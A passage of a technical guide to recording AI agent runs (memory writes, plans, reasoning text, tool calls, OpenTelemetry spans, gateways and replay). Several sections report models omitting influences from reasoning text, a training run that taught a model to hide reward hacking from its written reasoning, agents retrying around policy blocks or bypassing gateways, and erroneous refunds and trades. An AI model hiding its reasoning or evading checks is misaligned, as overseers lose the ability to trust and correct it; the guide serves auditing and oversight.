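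The record should also include errors that the agent recovers from. In *MatToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of materials science software, about 30% of the inspected screen-based runs contained at least one grounding error, and the agent corrected itself in half of those. In one run where it did not, repeated misclicks opened 19 data grids before the agent ran out of steps. A log of final results would show that this run failed but would omit the errors the agent corrected in other runs.

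### Memory and retrieved documents

A memory entry is an interpretation that an agent may reuse long after the original input has left its context. In the dental errand, the user might have written "I'm teaching on Wednesdays this term", which the agent stored as "User teaches on Wednesdays". Omitting "this term" would have caused the wrong booking a year later. A record of each memory write should therefore contain the stored text, the time, the module that wrote it, its source messages and any entry it replaced. It should also mark the entry as a quotation, an extracted fact or an inference. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) stores raw sources separately from the memory distilled from them, and keeps facts tied to a source apart from inferences that the agent may revise.

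A list of source messages is still weaker evidence than it looks. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, audited 400 memory writes by breaking each memory $m$ into the claims, relations and qualifications $q$ that it requires. The evidence $E$ supports the memory only if it supports all of them:

$$Y(m, E) = 1 \quad \text{if every } q \in Q(m) \text{ has support in } E, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

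A memory such as "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence of the move, the job, and the causal link between them. When the cited messages seemed insufficient, adding up to 12 passages from the earlier history supplied the missing evidence in about 60% of cases. Between 17% and 21% of all memory writes remained unsupported. These figures are estimates because language models produced the reference labels, but they suggest that an auditor who relies only on the citations will reject many valid memories. The builder should therefore keep the whole history up to the moment of writing.

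Checking memories automatically before storing them is no substitute for this. The models that Liu and Zhao used for such checks accepted between 59% and 89% of the unsupported memories.

Each memory read should have its own record in the log, containing the query, the entries returned with their scores and versions, and the entries that reached the prompt. Retrieved documents need the same fields, plus the document's version, the exact passage and whatever the harness cut from it. The highest-ranked results that did not reach the prompt are the rejected alternatives. If a newer note, "No teaching this term", ranked sixth and the harness passed on only five, the log would show that the agent had the correction in storage but never saw it.

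A retrieved item can also interfere with how an agent reads the current screen. When Choi and colleagues gave an agent full screenshots from past tasks, it misread screens less often (69.6%, down from 73.1%) but made grounding errors more often (36.1%, up from 27.5%). Anyone investigating a missed click therefore needs to know which old images were in the prompt.

An item's presence in the prompt doesn't prove that the agent used it or that the item justified the action. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. They record influence and support as different relations in a provenance graph.

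### Contaminated information

Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested what happens when an error enters through perception. They ran the same tasks with clean inputs and with inputs they had deliberately damaged, for example by swapping table columns, adding text-recognition errors or putting a watermark on an image. The experiment produced 614 pairs of runs on 32 tasks with three models. For each pair, they reduced the traces to their structure, such as which agent acted and which tool it called, and counted the edits needed to turn one structure into the other. They divided this count by the length of the longer trace to get a distance between 0 (identical) and 1.

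In 40.3% of the pairs, the damaged run took a different route but reached the same answer as the clean run, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the difference. In one spreadsheet task, stray symbols in numeric cells lengthened the run from three steps to nine. Mazhar and colleagues use "recovery" to mean a return to the clean run's answer, which could itself be wrong. Some divergence is ordinary variation, although repeated clean runs differed little, with a mean distance of about 0.05.

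In another 15.3% of the pairs, the answer changed while the structure stayed nearly the same. For example, when an image had a watermark, the same agents made the same kinds of tool call, but the final list lacked some of the fractions that the clean run had found. A structural trace omits the content of each output, so it can't show where the fractions disappeared. A perception record could, because it would contain the image and the list that the visual agent read from it. Both the structure and the answer changed in another 39.9% of the pairs, and neither did in the remaining 4.5%.

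### Saliency maps and confidence scores

A *saliency map* applies feature attribution to an image by marking the regions the model's output was most sensitive to. One simple version computes $|\partial f_c(x) / \partial x_i|$ for each pixel $x_i$, which measures how much a small change in that pixel would alter the score $f_c$ of the chosen label. If a detector reports a cart in corridor A and the map highlights a warning sign beside the cart, the detector may have learned to associate such signs with carts, which the label alone would not show.

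A map shows which region of the input mattered but not why. For example, a highlighted menu doesn't show whether the model treated the menu as open or closed. If the raw input was stored, the builder can test the map by covering the highlighted region and running the module again. This test also works for commercial LLMs whose internal computations the builder can't access.

A confidence score is useful for deciding which readings a person should check. It is *calibrated* if, among all readings with a score of 0.9, about 90% are correct. But calibration is an average over a set of inputs. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.9 to 1,000 images and is right about 855 of 900 daytime images and 45 of 100 night images. It is right 900 times in total, so it is perfectly calibrated at that score, but it is wrong about most of the night images. The record should therefore include the kind of input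 used to measure calibration. A score that an LLM generates as text, such as "confidence: 0.9", means little until somebody has compared such scores with actual error rates.

A score for the reading also doesn't measure the quality of the source. A module can justifiably give a high score to its reading of "15:00" from an outdated page. Mazhar and colleagues argue that safeguards based on confidence scores and tool failures miss errors that don't change the course of the run, though they did not test such safeguards. Scores for single readings can also hide instability over time. In Tempe, each label could have had a high score when the system assigned it, and the repeated changes would still have been a warning. A perception record should therefore link successive readings of the same object and count how often the label changes. Raza and colleagues list communicating uncertainty among the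 major gaps in explaining agents.

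## Recording plans and stated reasons

An agent can make different choices from the same perceptions and memories. In the dental errand, an agent that knew about both open slots could have booked Thursday, asked the user about Wednesday, or telephoned the practice. A plan record shows which option the agent chose, what the plan was meant to achieve, and which options the agent rejected. Some planners compute a reason that anyone can check, while a language model only writes one, so readers also need to know where the recorded reasons came from.

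### What a plan record contains

Suppose the booking site refuses the Thursday slot because another patient has just taken it. The plan record might then look like this.

| Field | Entry for the dental errand |
|---|---|
| Goal as understood | Move Tuesday's appointment to an afternoon later this week |
| Requirements | Starts after 12:00, Wednesday to Friday, user is free |
| Constraints | Keep Tuesday's appointment until the site confirms a new one |
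| Ordered steps | 1. Book Thursday 15:00 (expect a confirmation number). 2. Cancel Tuesday (expect a cancellation notice). 3. Tell the user |
| Rejected alternatives | Wednesday 15:00, because a stored note says the user teaches |
| Revisions | 09:16, site refused the booking. Step 1 becomes "ask whether Wednesday 15:00 is possible"; steps 2 and 3 wait for the answer |

The goal needs its own field because an agent can carry out the wrong task without error. If it took "later in the week" to mean next week, every step after that would look sensible, and a reader could catch the mistake only by comparing the recorded goal with the user's words.

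Requirements describe the result, and constraints limit how the agent may reach it. An agent that cancelled Tuesday first and then booked Thursday would satisfy every requirement while breaking the constraint. An auditor who checked only the final calendar would miss the violation.

Each step should include the result the planner expects. Sado and colleagues describe a design called *goal-driven autonomy*, in which the planner gives a controller its actions and the states of the world it expects during execution. The controller compares these expectations with what it observes. When they differ, it looks for an explanation, such as a wrong model of the world, a perception error or a hidden factor, and may then set a new goal. The revision field should record the mismatch as the trigger for the change. The old steps should stay in the record, since a reader needs both versions to understand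 the change. Baier and colleagues list how to explain such changes as an open question in their field.

The record should also show which component filled in each field. Code may have copied a requirement from the user's message, and a search program may have rejected an alternative after computing its cost. A language model can list alternatives it never evaluated, so a reader should treat its list as a stated reason.

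### Asking a planner "why this and not that?"

A *symbolic planner* is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. It works from a *planning model*, which specifies what each action requires and changes. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) list questions a symbolic planner should be able to answer, starting with "Why did you do that?" They reject "because it got me closer to the goal" as an answer. In a long plan, the questioner may not see which later step depends on the action. Planners can show this with *causal links*, which connect an action to the later action it makes possible. In the dental errand, a causal link would connect the confirmed booking to the cancellation.

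In a short plan, the questioner more often means "Why did you do A rather than B?" This is a *contrastive question*, and B is its *foil*. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) proposes a wrapper around an existing planner that forces B and then replans from the resulting state. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns the question into a constraint and adds it to the planning model. If $\Pi$ is the set of valid plans, $c(\pi)$ the cost of a plan and $F \subseteq \Pi$ the set of valid plans that include the foil, the planner solves two problems:

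$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} c(\pi), \qquad \pi_F = \arg\min_{\pi \in F} c(\pi)$$

The explanation is the difference between the two plans. Suppose the parcel robot reaches the junction at 09:52, while a cart is blocking corridor A, and chooses corridor B. Someone asks why it did not take A, which is shorter.

| | Robot's plan | Plan with the foil |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Drive through B (5 minutes) | Wait for a porter to move the cart (6 minutes), drive through A (3 minutes) |
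| Arrival | 09:57 | 10:01 |
| Driving time | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |

The answer is that A would deliver the parcel four minutes later, because the robot would have to wait for a porter. This is a good reason only if the planner is minimising arrival time, since A may be the better route for saving battery power. Fox and colleagues make the same point about a plan that is longer but cheaper than its rival. The plan record therefore has to state which metric the planner used.

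With a strict deadline of 10:00, no valid plan would go through A, and the planner would return nothing. The explainer could then drop the deadline, replan, and find that the plan through A misses it by one minute. Proving that no plan exists is harder in general. According to Fox and colleagues, planners are typically not very effective at this, though model-checking tools can attempt a proof.

Since $F$ is a subset of $\Pi$, the foil can't be better than the planner's plan if that plan is optimal. But many planners stop at a plan that is good enough, so the person asking may have found a better one. In that case, the answer to "Why not B?" is that the planner missed it.

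*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* notes that the method works with any planner and so cannot answer questions about the planning process. It can align the planner's model with the user's. If the user knows that a porter is already standing next to the cart, the six-minute wait reveals the planner's wrong assumption. The answer is true of the planning model, but an auditor needs the perception record to check whether it was also true of the corridor. To repeat the comparison months later, the auditor also needs the saved planning model, starting state, metric and planner version.

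Contrastive answers suit questions about one part of a plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) calls these local questions. It calls questions about the whole plan global, and these tend to begin with "how" or "what". Answering a global question about a plan of several hundred steps requires a summary, which a pair of alternative plans does not provide.

### Beliefs and goals as reasons

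A belief-desire-intention agent can explain an action from its log of beliefs and goals, without replanning. Sado and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of answer with a boy who opens a window. He did so because he believed someone was outside, or because he wanted to see who it was. The parcel robot could likewise cite its belief that a cart blocked corridor A, or its goal of delivering before 10:00. Which answer is more useful depends on what the listener already knows. Someone standing beside the cart can already see it, so the deadline is the more useful answer for them.

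These reasons are more likely to be faithful than most, because the program selects its plan by reading the same data structures that the explanation quotes. But they are incomplete. The agent may hold hundreds of beliefs, and the explainer has to pick the few that affected the choice. "Corridor A was blocked" also doesn't explain why the robot chose corridor B over waiting. To explain that, the log would need to include the other options and the rule the deliberator used to choose among them.

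### Plans and reasons written by a language model

An LLM planner writes its plan as text, often after some *reasoning text*, the step-by-step text a model produces before it answers or acts. When asked why it chose Thursday rather than Wednesday, it writes more text but does not plan again with Wednesday unless the builder arranges a second run. Even then, neither run is guaranteed to have minimised a cost function. The plan and the reasons are both self-reports. The plan is easier to check because the actions it lists can later be compared with the execution log. The reasoning text is about what caused the model's output, which an ordinary log does not show.

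Researchers get around this by introducing a likely cause themselves. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test in which models answered each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning text should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

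*Lie to Me* (2026) ran a hint test on 12 models and found higher rates of acknowledgment. The reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 7,161 (69.7%) of the 10,276 answers that a hint had influenced. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also differed within a model family, with Qwen3.5-27B at 68.3% and QwQ-32B at 56.3%. A builder therefore has to measure the model that the agent uses.

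The two results, about 30% and then 70% a year later, are not directly comparable because the models and the scoring differ. Scoring alone can change the results substantially. *Lie to Me* used another LLM, Claude Sonnet, as its main judge of whether a text acknowledged the hint, and a two-stage pipeline as a second method. Compared with the judge, the pipeline raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's score to 97.6% but lowered OLMo-3.1-32B-Think's from 81.0% to 71.9%. Both tests also cover only causes that the researchers planted. A text can mention the hint and still misstate how much it mattered, or leave out another influence that nobody tested.

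### When training reaches the reasoning text

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for *reward hacking* (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can reduce such a penalty by reward hacking less or by writing about it less.

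*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes figures on one training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, the model used terms related to hacking 61% less often, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who tracked only the wording would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

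Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning no longer affected the training signal. The model in that run mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty probably caused the change. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the same mistake in a larger run could have a weaker or stronger effect.

A model may also be able to shape its reasoning text on request. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models control what they write while reasoning. A high score shows that a model can leave things out when told to, which weakens the argument that reasoning text must be honest because the model has no control over it. It doesn't show that the model leaves things out unprompted.

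### What reasoning text is still good for

Imperfect reasoning text can still reveal misconduct that the actions alone would not. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a second LLM that read the reasoning text of o3-mini, an older reasoning model, as it worked on coding tasks. This monitor could be far more effective at catching reward hacking than one that saw only actions and outputs. GPT-4o, a weaker model, was good enough to serve as the monitor. The paper also reports that light training against such a monitor can produce more capable and better-aligned agents, but Google's run shows that the same training can teach the model to stop writing down what the monitor looks for.

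A model's admission of a shortcut in its reasoning text is much stronger evidence than its silence. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 100 of 1,000 runs and never admits to one it did not take. If it is silent about 11.2% of its shortcuts, it admits about 89 and hides about 11, so about 1.2% of the 911 runs without an admission contain a shortcut. If training that penalizes or rewards the reasoning text raises the silence rate to 36.4%, that share rises to 3.9%. Silence lowers the estimate from 10% in both cases, but much less in the second. An auditor who wants to rely on silence should therefore ask whether training ever penalized or rewarded the model's reasoning text.

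The text is an easy source of hypotheses for a developer. If it mentions the note about Wednesdays, the developer can delete the note, rerun the step and see whether the choice changes. An auditor can also use the text to establish what the model wrote before acting, which matters if the agent later gives the user a different account. The text should not be the only evidence that a run complied with policy. The log should store it unedited as a signal from the model, record the model version with it, and keep it separate from the plan that the executor received.

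### Comparing planned and executed steps

*Plan adherence* is the degree to which an agent carries out its plan. Measuring it requires a record of the plan, a record of the executed steps, and a rule for matching them. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues measured it in *From Plan to Action* (2026), using 21,120 trajectories of SWE-agent, a program that lets an LLM repair software. SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code (navigation, N), write a test that fails because of the bug (reproduction, R), edit the code (patch, P), and test the result (validation, V). The researchers used a program to assign each action to a phase, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two human annotators on a sample of 320 actions.

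Let $\Phi$ be the set of $m$ planned phases, $L$ the set of phases that occur in the run, and $i_k$ the step at which phase $k$ first occurs. Liu and colleagues compute three scores:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\Phi \cap L|}{|\Phi|}, \qquad \text{order} = \frac{\text{LIS}(i_1, \ldots, i_m)}{m}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup L|}$$

LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, so the order score is the largest share of planned phases that first occurred in the right order. In one example, the four phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence is 1, 8, 10, so the order score is 3/4. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases the plan does not contain. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three scores, which is the cube root of their product.

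| Phases in the run | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N R P V P V | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R N P V | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| N P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| N, old tests, R P V | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |

A skipped phase lowers both coverage and order, so it reduces the overall score twice. Only the first occurrence of each phase matters, so a run of N R P V P scores a perfect 1 even though the agent changed the code again at the end and submitted it untested. In software repair, skipping that last test may matter most, and a builder could add a separate check for untested final changes.

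Adherence to a plan is weak evidence that the plan influenced the agent. When Liu and colleagues removed the standard plan from the prompt, Devstral-small, one of the four models they tested, still mostly navigated, reproduced, patched and validated in that order, presumably because it had learned the routine in training. An auditor comparing such a run with the standard plan would find a close match, even though the plan was not in the prompt.

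### Bad plans and good deviations

All four models resolved more issues with the standard plan than with no plan. But a plan with a phase missing was worse than no plan. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), a survey of agent testing and debugging, highlights this result, citing an earlier version of the study with about 10,000 trajectories. Incomplete plans likely do worse because they suppress useful steps the models would otherwise take. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, for example, wrote reproduction tests more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only that phase.

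Much of the damage to DeepSeek-R1's performance had little to do with strategy. When the reproduction phase was removed, the model produced malformed tool calls in 349 of the 497 issues, and many of those runs ended early. Adding a harmless final step, a summary of the changes, led to the same failure in 413 issues. Because almost any change to the prompt harmed this model, its results are little help in judging what makes a plan good. All four models are much weaker than the strongest agents of late 2026, which may be less affected by a poor plan.

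Higher plan adherence was associated with success only for some models. Resolved issues had significantly higher adherence scores than unresolved ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but the difference was not significant for DeepSeek-V3. For GPT-5 mini, resolved issues tended to have lower scores, though not significantly, because the model often skipped reproduction on easy issues and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. A low score for GPT-5 mini may therefore mean only that the bug was easy to find.

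Agents sometimes resolved an issue without a plan but failed with the standard one. This happened in 96 model-issue pairs across the four models, though only 31 of these differences remained after Liu and colleagues allowed for random variation between runs. In the cases they inspected, the model had followed the plan and written a faulty reproduction test, then kept changing the code to satisfy it. It should have departed from the plan and dropped the test. Liu and colleagues also suspect that some models had memorised the fix from their training data, in which case skipping the test reflects memory more than judgement.

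A model can also depart from its plan because it forgets it. As a run gets longer, the model has more error messages and file contents to attend to besides the plan. When Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan every five steps, all four models resolved more issues. Frequent small departures late in a long run, with no new information to prompt them, suggest this kind of forgetting.

The phase scores cannot be used to distinguish a justified change from drift, because they compare the run only with the original plan. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), where GPA stands for goal, plan and action, uses an LLM judge for the comparison. The judge is instructed to accept necessary replanning if the agent then follows the revised plan. This is closer to what an auditor wants to know, though Liu and colleagues object that such judges are costly and potentially unstable. The judge also needs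 a plan to compare with. If the trace has no section labelled as a plan, the judge is instructed to infer one from the model's thinking or to-do lists, so the result depends on how the judge interprets them.

A versioned plan record makes the comparison easier. In the dental errand, asking the user about Wednesday departs from the first plan but follows the 09:16 revision, which has a recorded trigger and still satisfies the constraint about keeping Tuesday's appointment. Cancelling Tuesday at that point would break the constraint under either version. The times matter because a revision that the planner wrote after the action is a justification and can't have guided it. A builder can have the harness refuse any action that matches no step of the current plan until the planner has entered a revision and its trigger. The model may then learn to write a revision before every action as a formality,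 so the log should also count revisions. High adherence to a plan that changes at every step is uninformative, because the plan no longer constrains the agent.

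## Recording actions and their effects

An agent can have a sound plan and still carry it out incorrectly. Suppose an online shop's support agent plans the correct €40 refund for order 1187 but puts the order number in the amount field, so the payment tool sends €1,187. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) includes a refund error of this kind among six recorded agent failures. The plan record would show the correct amount, so an investigator also needs a record of what the agent executed.

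### Intention, call, result and effect

An execution record should store four things separately. The *intended action* is the plan step and the tool call that the model proposed. The *issued call* is the request that the program sent to the tool, with all its arguments. The *result* is the tool's reply, and the *effect* is the change in the world, such as money arriving in the customer's account. A log that lacks one of these can mislead readers, as variations on the refund show.

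| Missing | What the log shows | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Intended action | The tool sent €1,187 and reported success | The agent had decided that the shop owed €1,187 |
| Issued call | The plan was a €40 refund, and the tool reported success | The customer received €40 |
| Result | The agent requested a €40 refund | The provider paid it, when in fact it refused the request |
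| Effect | The agent requested a €40 refund and the call timed out | No money moved, so the agent can safely try again |

A program should log each call in its own entry as the call is sent, because the program may not send what its settings specify. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compared repeated runs of agents on synthetic financial tasks. The logs listed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words), but the requests did not include that setting.

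A tool's result can also differ from its effect. A payment provider may accept a refund that the customer's bank rejects two days later. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, the log contains a call to a tool that passes a problem to a human, but doesn't show whether the escalation was completed. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) describes separate events for a tool's intent, call and result, so a builder would have to add a fourth for the effect.

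The harness can record an effect by running a separate query after the call, such as asking the provider for the refund's status, and storing the answer with its time and source. It should also save the old value before a database change. If an agent overwrites a customer's address, the reply "1 row updated" confirms the change but doesn't include the old address, which is needed to undo it.

### The OpenTelemetry record of a tool call

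OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the *span*, a record of one operation with its start and end times and a link to the operation that contains it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for executing a tool. In the April 2026 version, this span has eight fields.

| Field | Requirement level | In the refund |
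|---|---|---|
| Operation name | Required | execute_tool |
| Error type | Required if the operation ended in an error | (none) |
| Tool name | Recommended | issue_refund |
| Call identifier | Recommended if available | call_82 |
| Tool description | Recommended if available | "Refund a payment" |
| Tool type | Recommended if available | function |
| Arguments | Opt-in | order 1187, amount 1187, currency EUR |
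| Result | Opt-in | "accepted" |

Opt-in fields stay empty unless someone turns them on, so a record can follow the conventions and still contain only the fact that issue_refund ran without an error. Nian and colleagues would call this action covered but not recoverable, because it appears in the log without the details needed to reconstruct it.

These fields are off by default because arguments and results may contain sensitive information. The conventions offer three choices for a model's input and output messages, which may also be sensitive and are often large. A program can leave the content out (the default), record it on the span, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the third for production systems with sensitive data or a high volume of records, since the separate store can have its own access rules. The builder then has to keep the stored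 content for as long as the trace, or an auditor will find references to deleted content.

Recording the messages also allows the call the model proposed to be compared with the call the program issued. The model's output message contains the proposed call, and the tool span contains the arguments that the program passed to the tool. If both use the same call identifier, a script can match them and flag any difference. It can also compare the tool's result with the model's next input to detect whether the harness shortened the result.

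The tool span has no fields for a tool call's effect or for retries, blocks and approvals, so builders have to add their own. They should also store the version of the conventions with each trace. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.38 was the first to include details of tool calls, and OpenTelemetry tells existing recording software built for version 1.36 or earlier to keep emitting the old format by default. Two agents that both "support OpenTelemetry" may therefore leave different records. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. In August they were still under development and had no official release.

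### Retries, fallbacks, blocked calls and approvals

Nian and colleagues observe that current traces rarely represent retries, fallbacks and approvals as distinct phases. Suppose the log in their leaked-email example shows only a query for customer records and then a sent email. It omits that a policy check blocked an earlier email, the agent changed the content and tried again, and a person approved the second attempt. An auditor can't tell from this log whether the agent sent the email without incident or retried to get around the policy.

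Every attempt at an action should have its own record, and the record of a retry should link to the attempt it repeats. This matters most after a timeout, which shows only that no reply arrived in time. If the agent requests a €40 refund, gets no reply for 30 seconds and sends the request again, the customer may receive €80. A log that keeps only the successful second attempt would show one refund of €40. The log should give the first attempt's result as "unknown" until a query establishes what happened. Many payment services accept an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets them recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The log should include this key because it shows whether the two requests could have caused two payments.

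A *fallback* replaces something that failed, for example with another model or a default value. When Khatchadourian's program could not extract a valid decision from a model's answer, it entered the last label on the list, which was "investigate" for transaction alerts and "quarantine" for data problems. These defaults aren't marked in the logs, so a reader could mistake them for the model's decisions. The program also rewrote some logs with empty lists of tool outputs. A record should mark values that came from a fallback and distinguish a missing result from a tool that returned nothing.

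The record of an approval needs more detail than that of a blocked call, which needs only the proposed arguments and the blocking rule. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that checks tool calls before they run and can suspend the agent for up to five minutes while it waits for a human. The reviewer sees the tool's name, its full arguments and any risk signals, then allows or blocks the call. The record should include what the reviewer saw, because someone who saw only "issue_refund" did not knowingly approve a refund of €1,187. It should also distinguish a refusal from a request that expired unanswered.

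If a log contains no approval, either nobody gave one or the program failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may be needed to tell these cases apart. A builder could also have the program write an entry such as "approval not required under rule 12".

### Three places to record

A builder can record actions inside the agent's own code, at a gateway that every tool call must pass, or in the operating system. Two examples illustrate the differences, the refund and a clean-up script that a coding agent runs on its own computer.

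| Recording point | Sees of the refund | Sees of the clean-up script | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's code | Plan step, proposed call, retries, arguments, reply | The command and its output | Calls from code that nobody set up for recording |
| Gateway | Arguments, reply, policy decision, approval | The command, if it passes through the gateway | The agent's reasons, and any call that bypasses the gateway |
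| Operating system | A connection to the payment provider, and possibly its content | Each file the script deletes | The plan step behind an event, and effects on other computers |

Recording inside the code gives the most context but takes the most work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that engineers have to find suitable places to record from in each agent framework, translate its operations into the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. The project has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing their plans and code.

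A gateway receives every call only if the agent has no other way to reach its tools. AEGIS intercepts calls in the software libraries that connect an agent to its model, then sends them to a gateway. Yuan and colleagues state that AEGIS doesn't protect against calls made outside those libraries. One remedy is to store the payment provider's password only at the gateway, so that a direct request from the agent fails.

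Recording in the operating system covers programs that the agent starts, even those not designed to be recorded. *AgentSight* (2025) does this with eBPF, a technology for running small, verified programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It captures the agent's encrypted network traffic and its *system calls*, the requests by which programs open files or start other programs. Connecting the two is difficult because a system call that deletes a file looks the same whether it carries out the plan or results from a mistake in the script. *AgentLoupe* (2026) proposes connecting them with causal labels inside the kernel.

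The model provider can supply another record. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic began a public beta of OpenTelemetry traces from its platform in October 2026. When a tool runs on the developer's computer, the provider can see the proposed call and the result that the developer's program returned to the model, but it can't confirm that the tool ran.

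An agent that makes payments needs at least a gateway record, and one that writes and runs its own scripts also needs a record from the operating system. Overlap between the two records helps show when the agent has bypassed the gateway, because the operating system will have logged a connection to the payment provider that the gateway never handled.

### What recording costs

Nian and colleagues report that the AEGIS gateway, which some of them helped to build, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive tool calls. The delay was 14.7 milliseconds at the 95th percentile and 23.1 at the 99th. At the median, 30 tool calls would add about a quarter of a second to an agent's run, while a single call to the model commonly takes 1 to 30 seconds.

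The measured time includes extracting the arguments, the round trip to the gateway, risk classification and the policy check, so it doesn't show how long recording alone takes. Yuan and colleagues ran the gateway locally, and a gateway in another data centre would add network time. Waiting for human approval can also add minutes.

Recording inside the code can be much faster because it needs no network trip. Chawla and Koul measured a median of 23 microseconds per recorded call when they kept the records in memory. In a separate test with a small model on a laptop, calls averaged 3,136 milliseconds with recording and 3,045 without, a difference well within the normal variation between calls.

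Storage may be the larger burden. Chawla and Koul's records took up at most 1.44 kilobytes per call, but their test agents were tiny. A prompt of 100,000 tokens is roughly 400 kilobytes of English text, so storing the full prompts from 50 such calls would take about 20 megabytes. Each prompt repeats most of the previous one, so a program can save space by storing each message once and referring to it afterwards.

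### Replaying a run

A *replay* repeats all or part of a recorded run. To resend a model request, a builder needs the full messages, the tool definitions, the model version and the sampling settings. OpenTelemetry spans can hold this information, but only if the builder turns on opt-in fields that are off by default. Repeating a whole run requires more data. *Repair or Resample* (2026) combines the recorded model and tool outputs with their order, the dependencies between them, the task and the software configuration. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) accompanies a public collection of 241,674 model calls from 10,056 agent sessions, detailed enough for anyone to resend the requests verbatim.

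Even an identical request may produce a different answer. A language model normally samples its words at random. A *seed* sets the starting point of the random number generator, but according to OpenTelemetry's description of the field, using the same seed only makes the same result more likely. Chawla and Koul note that hosted models can vary even at a temperature of zero. The environment also changes. By the time somebody repeats the refund, the order's status may be "refunded", and the agent will reasonably do something else.

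Khatchadourian measured how much repeated runs differ. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, handled each of 50 synthetic data problems three times. All three runs reached the same decision in 84% of the cases, but they used the same set of tools in only 56% and called them in the same order in 26%. Conversely, in three cases of another task, GPT-OSS 20B called the same tools in the same order every time but did not always reach the same decision. Anyone who reports that an agent "repeated its behaviour" should therefore specify whether they compared its decisions, the tools it used or the order in which it called them.

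The number of runs affects the result as well. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that makes one decision with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, independently in each run. The probability that $k$ runs all agree is

$$P(k) = 0.9^k + 0.1^k$$

which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. For two runs it is 82%, so an auditor who reruns this agent once will usually see the original decision again and may wrongly conclude that the agent always makes it.

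A *full replay* avoids this variation by returning the recorded output for every model and tool call. It can reproduce the run exactly, but it tests only the code between those calls. Chawla and Koul's *cut-point replay* reuses some recorded outputs and runs the remaining steps live. In one of their incidents, a user wanted to trade about $1,000 of stock, but the tool read the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The replay takes the model's original order from the record and passes it to a repaired tool that limits the value of a trade. If the tool refuses the order, the repair works for this incident. A full replay would return the recorded sale regardless of what the repaired tool did.

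To see what such tests catch, Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools in their six incidents. The cut-point tests detected 51 of them, including every change that let the recorded unsafe action through again. Another 110 could not have been detected by any test based on the same recordings, for example because the recorded input never reached the altered code. A recording tests only one input and can't show how often a model would propose the same bad trade. Chawla and Koul used simulated models throughout this benchmark.

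A replay also depends on complete recording. If a tool reads the clock or a database without logging the value, calling it again with the same arguments can give a different result. A call that the developer forgot to mark will run live during the replay, possibly unnoticed. If a live step leads the agent to make a new call, the record has no result for it, so Khatchadourian recommends deciding in advance how to handle such calls.

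Live steps can also repeat real effects, such as sending the same payment twice. Chawla and Koul advise running destructive tools in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the environment. *AgentReplay* (2026), which measures the speed of model servers, avoids the problem by following the recorded sequence and simulating only how long each tool took.

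## Recording messages between agents and to users

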